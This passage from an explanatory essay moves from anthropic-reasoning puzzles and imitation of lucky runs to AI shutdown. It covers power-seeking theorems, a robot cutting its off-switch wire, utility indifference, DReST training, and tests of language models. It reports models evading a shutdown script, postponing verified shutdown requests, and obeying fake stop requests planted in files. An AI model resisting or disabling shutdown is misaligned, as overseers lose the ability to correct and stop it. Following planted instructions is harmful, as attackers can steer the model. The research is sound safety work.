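The cases rest on the self-sampling assumption, that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in their reference class. Bostrom takes this class to include every intelligent observer who will ever live. In one example, a machine creates a person in cell 1, tosses a fair coin, and creates 99 more people in other cells only if it lands heads. Someone who learns that they are in cell 1 should then be about 99 per cent confident of tails, because a random person is certain to be in cell 1 after tails but has only a 1 per cent chance of being there after heads.

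The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before learning their cell number, the person should favour heads by 100 to 1, since heads produces 100 times as many people. Learning that they are in cell 1 favours tails by 100 to 1. The two effects cancel, leaving even odds between heads and tails.

In Lazy Adam, Adam and Eve are the only people so far and will have billions of descendants if they have a child. Adam would like a deer without having to hunt. He and Eve firmly decide to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the chance of such a deer is one in a million, and a child would bring the total number of people who ever live to ten billion. Under self-sampling, the calculation is as follows:

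- Before Adam considers his place in history, the odds against a deer are about 1,000,000 to 1.
- If a deer comes, there will only ever be two people, so the chance of being one of the first two is 1.
- If no deer comes, that chance is 2 in 10 billion, or 1 in 5 billion.
- Being one of the first two people therefore favours a deer by 5 billion to 1. The final odds are 5,000,000,000 / 1,000,000, or 5,000 to 1 in favour of a deer.

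Under self-indication, the world without a deer gets 5 billion times as much weight before Adam considers which person he is, because it contains 5 billion times as many people. This cancels the factor of 5 billion in favour of a deer, so the chance of a deer returns to one in a million.

If Adam used self-sampling to calculate his empowerment over the deer, he would get almost exactly 1 bit, because he expects a deer with the plan but not without it. An outside observer who knew the real chances would give him zero. Adam's false score comes from the probabilities he uses. Defining empowerment by intervention does not correct this, because he would expect the deer even if someone else had imposed the plan on him.

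The supposed power is hard to use repeatedly. In the book chapter *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom notes that Adam would need to intend many more descendants to get a deer on several mornings. With ten billion people depending on the outcome, a plan that required two deer, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, would still have odds of 200 to 1 against it.

In UN++, the story moves to the year 2100, when a world government of that name expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening. It resolves that after any burst that does happen, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of people who will ever live. If each burst multiplied the total by a thousand, the odds under self-sampling would be about 111 to 1 against any particular burst. The chance that none of ten bursts would happen would rise from one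 in ten billion to about 91 per cent.

In the Quantum Joe example, Joe is the only person in the universe. He builds a device that produces a random digit, and another device makes ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. The physical chance of zero is 10 per cent, but if Joe reasons by self-sampling, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in its favour. Schwarz has a similar example in which an even value for an unmeasured digit of a physical constant would destroy humanity, and an odd value would ensure its survival for millions of years. Reasoning from our early place in history would then make us almost certain that the digit is even, although it is a fixed fact about nature.

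### Expecting a deer and causing one

Bostrom replies that Adam has reason to predict a deer but cannot make one appear. Suppose Adam had existed and had not adopted the plan. To find out what would have happened if he had adopted it, we should imagine a world with the same laws of nature and the same history up to that morning. The deer would have been wherever they actually were, so almost certainly none would have come. For Adam, the plan is a sign that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it does not cause the deer to come.

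People today can see this more easily than Adam because they know that they exist. If Adam adopted the plan and billions of people were born anyway, no deer came. Adam lacks this evidence because he does not know whether anyone will be born after him. He can reason correctly from what he knows and still be wrong, as a few people will be under any rule for handling probabilities.

The same reply applies to UN++, which is harder to dismiss because people might one day create such a government. Bostrom denies that we already have the power to prevent bursts just because we can create UN++ and would then have reason to expect none. We can have reason to expect no bursts if we adopt the plan, and also know that if we do not adopt it, adopting it would have made no difference. Bostrom adds that anyone who accepts self-sampling should consider it extremely unlikely that the plan will ever go into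 effect. If it did, either the coincidences would occur or we would be among the very first of an enormous number of people, and both are improbable.

For Joe, the difficulty comes from the philosopher David Lewis's principle that people should match their confidence in an event to its known physical chance. Bostrom answers that the principle has an exception for people with certain kinds of extra information, and that Joe's knowledge of being the first person counts.

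This defence works against the charge of magical powers. It also fits how a supervisor would measure control, since the supervisor cares about how the world would respond to different choices. But Bostrom concedes that Adam should still expect a deer and Joe should still expect a zero. In a related case, Eve should consider her risk of pregnancy negligible, whatever she knows about human biology. Bostrom calls these results "deeply counterintuitive". In the book, he treats them as reason enough to replace the assumption with a theory that allows narrower reference classes, but he has no further argument against someone willing to accept them.

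The predictions can also affect what people do. According to Bostrom, UN++ should adopt the plan under decision theories that do not require a causal link, provided the bursts were harmful enough. Under a causal theory, it should not adopt the plan unless a long run of coincidences counted as causation. In that case, UN++ would have reason to adopt the plan only if it already expected to do so. Anthropic decision theory can be applied without settling which probabilities are right, but it still requires specifying how much Adam values his descendants.

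Self-indication removes the strange predictions, and *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends it as treating possible observers in the same way as actual ones. Bostrom objects with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run a cheap experiment to decide between them, the philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is a trillion times likelier. Neither assumption changes anything for Aaronson's solver, because every solver alive after the test guessed correctly.

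### Models that imitate lucky runs

A practical version of the problem arises when engineers train AI models on successful runs. In a method popular around 2022, a model such as the well-known Decision Transformer learned to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the total reward the agent went on to earn. Engineers then used the model to predict the actions that went with a high reward.

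Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails in a gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third is also a gamble. The training data contain all three equally often. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble that averages −2.5. A model that imitates those runs will therefore earn on average

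⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not help, because the runs the model imitates never include the failed gambles. Discarding those gambles is like interviewing only the travellers who escaped Death.

Paster and colleagues also prove when imitation will reliably achieve a goal: selecting the runs that reached the goal must not change the environment's probabilities, given what the agent did. The logic puzzle meets this condition because the right setting always makes the formula true. The travellers' case does not, because selecting survivors changes where Death appears to go after each choice. The original lever machine also fails to meet it if the goal is to light lamp 1, since the power stays on in every successful run.

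Their remedy, called ESPER, groups runs so that knowing a run's group does not help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each run's reward with its group's average, so that lucky and unlucky gambles count together. In the gambling game, where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 and a Decision Transformer scored −0.02. ESPER also scored higher at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent (0.99 to 0.80) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 to 0.57).

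*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler example. One action has a 1 per cent chance of earning 100, and another always earns 10. A model asked for 100 will choose the first, which earns only 1 on average. The paper's method also gives the model a description of the future to aim for, but trains that description to contain no information about chance events beyond what the agent's past and present already reveal. The model can then choose the best actions without assuming that chance events will turn out in its favour.

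Later work explains why imitating success remains useful despite these failures. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate of the policy that produced them. A policy that imitates them copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". The relative improvement in a single choice equals a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, which measures how much the chance of success varies across the actions that the original policy takes:

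action-influence = (standard deviation of the success rates / average success rate)².

Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Action-influence is 0.0001, and imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent. For the solver with 20 variables, action-influence is about a million, and imitating the survivors raises the success rate from one in a million to certainty. For the travellers, action-influence is zero because both cities are equally dangerous. The formula therefore gives different values for the solver, whose survival depended only on its answer, and the travellers, whose survival also depended on Death's coin.

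Russo's guarantee covers only the chance of success, however success is defined. In the example by Yang and colleagues, suppose the original policy chooses each action half the time, and an engineer defines success as earning at least 100. A policy that imitates the successful runs always gambles, which doubles the chance of earning 100 from 0.5 to 1 per cent but cuts the average reward from 5.5 to 1. Russo warns that reward thresholds can increase the measured improvement while moving the policy away from its real objective.

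Other researchers try to separate luck from skill within a single run. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a test in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a fair coin does. When a run on the luck branch earns 1, its last action should get no credit, and its first action should get less credit than the first action of a winning run on the skill branch. None of the existing methods they tested assigned credit correctly to both actions.

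Li and colleagues' own method replays a recorded run with some of its actions replaced and compares the rewards. It keeps the recorded chance events wherever the replay matches the original and draws new ones wherever it does not. The surviving traveller failed to make this comparison. The environment's ordinary probabilities do not determine which chance events would have followed a different action in that run, so the method needs an additional assumption. Li and colleagues assume that the chance events after different actions are independent. They show that this assumption does not change which policy is best, but it can affect how much credit an action gets in a particular run.

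Removing luck can also make learning less precise. *Look Back* (2026) analyses a method that exposes a group of runs to the same chance events, so that comparing them cancels the luck they share. However, the whole group then depends on a single draw of those events, which matters if the best action varies with the draw. In an example with groups of eight, the method gives less noisy estimates than a standard alternative only if pure luck has at least 2.5 times the effect of chance events that change how well an action works. If there is no luck to cancel, the method's estimates are never less noisy.

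## Should a measure register the disabling of an off switch?

Suppose the lever robot can reach the wire that connects the supervisor's switch to its power supply. It can cut the wire and still have time to pull a lever. If it cuts the wire, the supervisor can no longer stop it, although the levers, the lamps and the robot's program are the same as before.

| Score | Switch working | Wire cut |
|---|---|---|
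| Empowerment, all futures | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| POWER, all futures | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Empowerment, surviving futures only | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, surviving futures only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Largest change in probability from the never-started world | ½ | 1 |

The survival-conditioned scores stay the same because they already leave out the futures that cutting the wire prevents. For a supervisor who wants to know whether a robot is gaining power, this is a fault that gets worse as oversight gets stricter. If the supervisor would have shut the robot down 99 times in 100, cutting the wire raises unconditional empowerment from 0.02 bits to 2, while the conditioned score stays at 2 bits. The supervisor would also have to track the robot's chance of staying on.

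The conditioned score's insensitivity to the off switch may be useful when the score is the robot's own objective. A robot built to maximise this score would accept a failing battery to keep its fourth lamp, and for the same reason it would not give up a lamp to get rid of the switch. A robot built to maximise unconditional empowerment would give up a lamp to do so.

The table describes a robot that is about to pull a lever. Before it decides about the wire, the robot has about 2.09 bits of empowerment over the two steps, and a POWER of about 0.82 if it hardly discounts the future. Both figures are slightly higher than after the cut, because cutting the wire gives up the option of leaving the power to chance. A supervisor who measures over both steps sees a high score as soon as the robot can reach the wire, but no increase when the robot cuts it. To detect the act itself, the supervisor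 has to compare the states that the two choices lead to. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking this way, with one action more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Cutting the wire leads to a state with a POWER of 0.8, compared with 0.65 for leaving it.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Whether an agent would cut the wire depends on its goal. Suppose someone writes five different numbers on cards and deals one card at random to each lamp and one to the off state. The robot will forever collect the number for whichever state it ends up in. It should leave the wire alone only if the off state gets the highest card, which happens in one deal out of five. In the other four, some lamp is worth more than being off, so the robot should cut the wire. These proportions don't depend on which numbers are on the cards or how likely a power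 cut is, as long as one is possible and cutting the wire carries no penalty.

Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of rewards in the same way when they prove that most reward functions favour staying on. If the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another, and the agent cannot reach either set any other way, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more futures as favour the other. An agent that is off has only one future. An agent that maximises its average reward over a very long time tends to keep more end points within reach, because that average depends on where it ends up.

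These results concern agents that choose perfectly for a given reward function. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends them to agents that learn a goal in training. Training rules out some goals but leaves others that would have produced the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

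Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these compatible goals at random, then faces a choice about shutdown in a situation unlike any in training. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can switch itself off for a single reward of 10, or go to a charging bay where it gets 3 on every visit. If discounting makes all its future visits worth as much as two immediate ones, the bay is worth 6, so the robot switches itself off. If we swap the two rewards, the bay is worth 20 and switching off is worth 3, so it goes to the bay instead. The swap doesn't affect training, because the robot never encountered either option in training.

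Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on. If the robot can keep returning to n such places, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners, none shared with another goal. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then favour staying on, which is 80 per cent for four places and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative, which excludes agents that would switch themselves off to avoid negative rewards.

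### Critics of the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions what Turner and colleagues' mathematics shows about real agents, without disputing the mathematics itself. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that the claim that agents will avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they will seek to disempower humanity. In Turner and colleagues' sense, even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

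Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the model represents shutdown. Suppose we replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. On the lever machine, if Dreamland had sixteen states, one of them would hold the highest of twenty cards in 80 per cent of deals, so the count would now favour leaving the wire alone instead of cutting it. Thorstad argues that either designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

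A further objection is that an agent's values are not assigned at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Those values could be reversed, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have held the reversed ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would not make Thorstad much more likely to commit a crime.

Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by considering only goals that fit the training. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that choosing among those goals at random is just as implausible. If its goal were chosen this way, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino snake if it had never seen one. Thorstad cites evidence that current models learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new cases. Krakovna and Kramar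 list random choice among the simplifying assumptions they want later work to test.

The CoinRun agent supports part of each position. It learned the wrong goal, but one that had always coincided with the reward in training, not a random one. Therefore, n/(n + 1) is not a realistic probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown. But the criticism doesn't affect POWER as a measure, because a robot that has cut the wire can achieve more of its possible goals than before, even if it was unlikely to want to cut it.

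The philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a similar conclusion about shutdown without counting goals. In Thornley's model, as Thorstad explains it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of its choice, not about whether it interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run, and reliably cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects from being shut down.

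Thorstad objects that people usually have a reason for asking a machine to stop. A dog wants to eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent that cares about people would take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, give a reason not to rely on this. The agent would need the goal of serving its user, so the method works only if designers have already solved most of the problem of giving agents the right goals.

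### When an agent gains by influencing its shutdown

A causal diagram can show whether a particular agent has anything to gain by interfering with its off switch. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, as in Carey and colleagues' lecturer example. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision could change its expected score through that variable, with the decision's other effects held fixed. This is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the score.

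In the original lever machine, no arrow leads from the robot's decision to the power, so the robot has no such incentive. Putting the wire within reach adds a path from the decision through the power and the lamps to the score. If a lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark row is worth 0, cutting the wire raises the expected score from ½ to 1, so the robot has the incentive. If a dark row is also worth 1, the robot gains nothing by cutting the wire, even though the diagram could be the same. A path is therefore necessary for an incentive, but it shows only that one is possible.

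In both cases, cutting the wire raises the robot's empowerment from 1 bit to 2. A designer can therefore remove the incentive to cut the wire without removing the ability, for example by making the robot's score independent of whether the power stays on.

Utility indifference, which Armstrong described in a 2010 report, does this by adding a correcting term to the agent's score. The term varies so that shutting down is always worth as much as staying on. Suppose that after action a the robot stays on with probability s, and that V(a) is its expected score in the futures where it stays on. With the correction, a shutdown is also worth V(a), so the total is

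s × V(a) + (1 − s) × V(a) = V(a).

The chance of survival drops out, leaving only the survival-conditioned value. If cutting the wire has even a small downside for the robot, it will leave the wire alone. The designer can achieve this by giving the robot the right compensation, without making it dislike interfering with switches.

But a robot with this objective plans as if shutdown were impossible, so, as Thornley and colleagues note, it has no incentive to stay able to shut down safely. Suppose a warehouse robot is holding a crate above a walkway when the supervisor might cut its power. Lowering the crate takes a minute, which is wasted if the power stays on. If the power goes off while the crate is still raised, the crate falls, but the correcting term still gives the robot the value it would have obtained by staying on. The robot therefore keeps the crate in the air. Conditioning on survival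 can also distort the robot's picture of the world. If the supervisor cuts the power only when there is a fire, V(a) covers only futures without a fire, and the robot plans as though there will never be one.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal also removes the incentive, but it takes into account the futures in which the agent shuts down. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent should prefer some one-hour runs to other one-hour runs, and some two-hour runs to other two-hour runs, but have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run.

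"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose a robot lacks a preference between sorting three parcels in one hour and sorting five in two hours. If it scored every run on a single scale, the two runs would need the same score, and adding a sixth parcel to the longer run would give the robot a reason to resist shutdown. Under POST, it would still choose at random even if the longer run contained fifty parcels.

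Thornley and colleagues argue that a robot that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because real agents rarely choose between definite run lengths. Such agents usually choose between actions that make each length more or less likely, and in those cases a capable agent that satisfies POST should never give anything up to change the odds. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did to a person who decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays someone to bias the coin, when they could simply have picked the option they wanted.

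*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly stronger condition, which Thornley derives from POST and some further assumptions. The agent maximises its expected score as though it could not change the probability of each run length. The robot holding the crate would then consider the short runs as well as the long ones. Lowering the crate delays the robot by a minute if the power stays on, but prevents an accident if the power goes off, so the robot would lower it unless a power cut were very unlikely.

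The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown always makes the robot give up something it could keep by allowing shutdown in some available way. Cutting the wire on the lever machine requires no sacrifice, so the condition does not stop the robot from doing it. If cutting the wire also lit a better lamp, the robot would have a positive reason to cut it. A robot that never gives up anything to change its odds of shutdown would also not spend a minute repairing a broken off switch.

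### Training agents to be neutral

To test whether training can produce this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues built gridworlds in which an agent collects coins of different values. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

They score agents in two ways. **Neutrality** is the entropy of the run length:

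Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that presses the button half the time scores 1, and an agent that always or never presses it scores 0. **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the run length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l).

Here C is the total value of the coins collected, with later coins discounted, and the maximum is over all policies. An agent that ends its run early and collects the coin worth 2 gets the maximum score.

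The training method is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and earns less for a run length that it has already chosen often. In run number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is how many earlier runs in the series had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if the agent chooses the long length again and about 1.11 (1/0.9) if it chooses the short one. If it had chosen each length once, the multiplier would be 1 for either length.

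An agent that knew which run it was in could alternate between long and short runs. DReST prevents this by making every run in the series look the same to the agent, so the best it can do is choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward has the highest possible Neutrality and Usefulness.

Their first agents stored a separate set of action probabilities for each situation, without a neural network. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds not used in training. In a later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, posted on LessWrong, the team fine-tuned two small language models on 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario offered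 good and bad versions of both a short run and a long run.

| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without a neural network, main gridworld | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, unseen gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, unseen gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, unseen tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
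| Llama-3.1-8B, unseen tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

For the language models, "ordinary" means the model before this fine-tuning. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST networks had higher Usefulness in unseen gridworlds, because the ordinary agents had done better in the gridworlds used for training. They suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts.

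The method needs only a rough estimate of m, the most the agent could collect. Thornley and colleagues left m out in another gridworld, where one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. That still allows a strong bias, because an agent that chooses one of two lengths 89 per cent of the time scores 0.5.

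An agent can score high on Neutrality and still have a lot of control over its shutdown. In these gridworlds, the agent's actions alone determine how long the run lasts, so the entropy of the run length equals the mutual information between the actions and the run length. By this measure, an agent that always presses the button exercises 0 bits of influence over its shutdown and a perfectly neutral agent exercises 1 bit, though both are able to press it. DReST removes the agent's preference for a longer run but not its control over the run's length.

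Whether these agents would make sacrifices to avoid shutdown when the outcome is uncertain is more important, and DReST does not train this directly. The LessWrong version tests it with 500 scenarios. In each, a model could make a longer run more likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score for any given run length. Fine-tuning reduced the average probability of choosing this option from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Before fine-tuning, it was the most likely choice in more than half of the scenarios for both models, compared with under 1 per cent for Qwen and none for Llama afterwards.

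Control scenarios showed that Qwen had learned roughly the intended rule. It was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown did not lower its score, and favoured doing so when that improved its score at each run length. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even then, so it seems to have learned something closer to a general rule against it. For a supervisor, Llama's mistake may be safer, since Qwen's rule would allow the lever robot to cut its wire when doing so did not reduce its performance.

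### The cost of being neutral

Thorstad objects mainly that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press the button and collect 99 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 99, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 50 on average. Both still have a Usefulness of 1, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying affects their chance of going to jail.

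Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that an agent in the real world would not choose its run length by tossing a coin. It would pursue its goal as if it could not change its chance of shutdown, and they expect such an agent to do most jobs well. They have not yet tested this, and their reply seems stronger for some jobs than others. A robot can sort parcels well while treating the supervisor's switch as beyond its influence. But if running out of charge also counts as a shutdown, a robot that never gives anything up to extend its run has no reason to drive to its charger. Designers would have to count only some ways of stopping as shutdowns, or give the robot a separate reason to recharge.

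Another difficulty is that an agent might build other agents that resist shutdown. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a defender of the proposal accepts that POST alone does not rule this out. The defender points out that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that building a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a training process that people could notice. A neutral agent would also not give up anything to hide what it was doing if the only benefit was to delay shutdown.

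POST is meant as a backup in case training gives an agent the wrong goals, so it would be of little use if it were as hard to instil as the right goals. Thornley and colleagues expect it to be easier, because run length is simple to observe and the rule does not depend on what people value. Nobody had compared the two directly when Cullen and colleagues published their results, and they list the comparison as future work.

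### Shutdown tests of language models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how widely used language models respond when told to stop. They inserted a shutdown request partway through a recording of a model at work and asked a model to continue from there. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of real developers working with AI). With six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, this made 63,000 tests.

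The requests included a plain "Stop now, please", an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which matters because an attacker might have sent the request. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

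Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. A model should ignore the fake request. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
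| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a model cannot verify a shutdown request and carries on, it may be resisting shutdown or may be sensibly cautious. Without verification, Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests and nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Once it could verify the genuine requests, it complied every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but an attacker could usually stop it with a fake one. Suspicion does not explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but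 not submitted it.

These rates measure behaviour. Every model in the main tests had the same options, and any model that can produce either a stop or a further command has 1 bit of control over the recorded result. Fable 5 and Qwen differ in how they use it. The tests also don't show whether a model could keep itself running against an operator's wishes, because the researchers blocked or limited what it could do next. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would appear fully compliant.

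An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, comes closer to measuring control because the models could interfere with the shutdown itself. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and answered later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested by giving clearer instructions about how to shut down.

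Thorstad takes these results as a reason not to infer a general drive to avoid shutdown. They also show that a model's behaviour can change greatly without a change in its control. GPT-5 resisted in most runs without the added instruction and in none with it, although the instruction didn't reduce its ability to interfere with the script. A model that avoids shutdown is therefore able to do so, but one that complies may have been unable to resist or may have chosen not to.

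To test control, a tester would tell the model in half of the trials to stay on by any means available inside a sealed environment, and in the other half to let itself be shut down. If the model were still running after every trial of the first kind and none of the second, it would have 1 bit of control over its shutdown, even if it had never ignored a genuine request to stop. A model that refused the instruction to stay on would score below its actual ability, so testers would also need evidence that it was trying.
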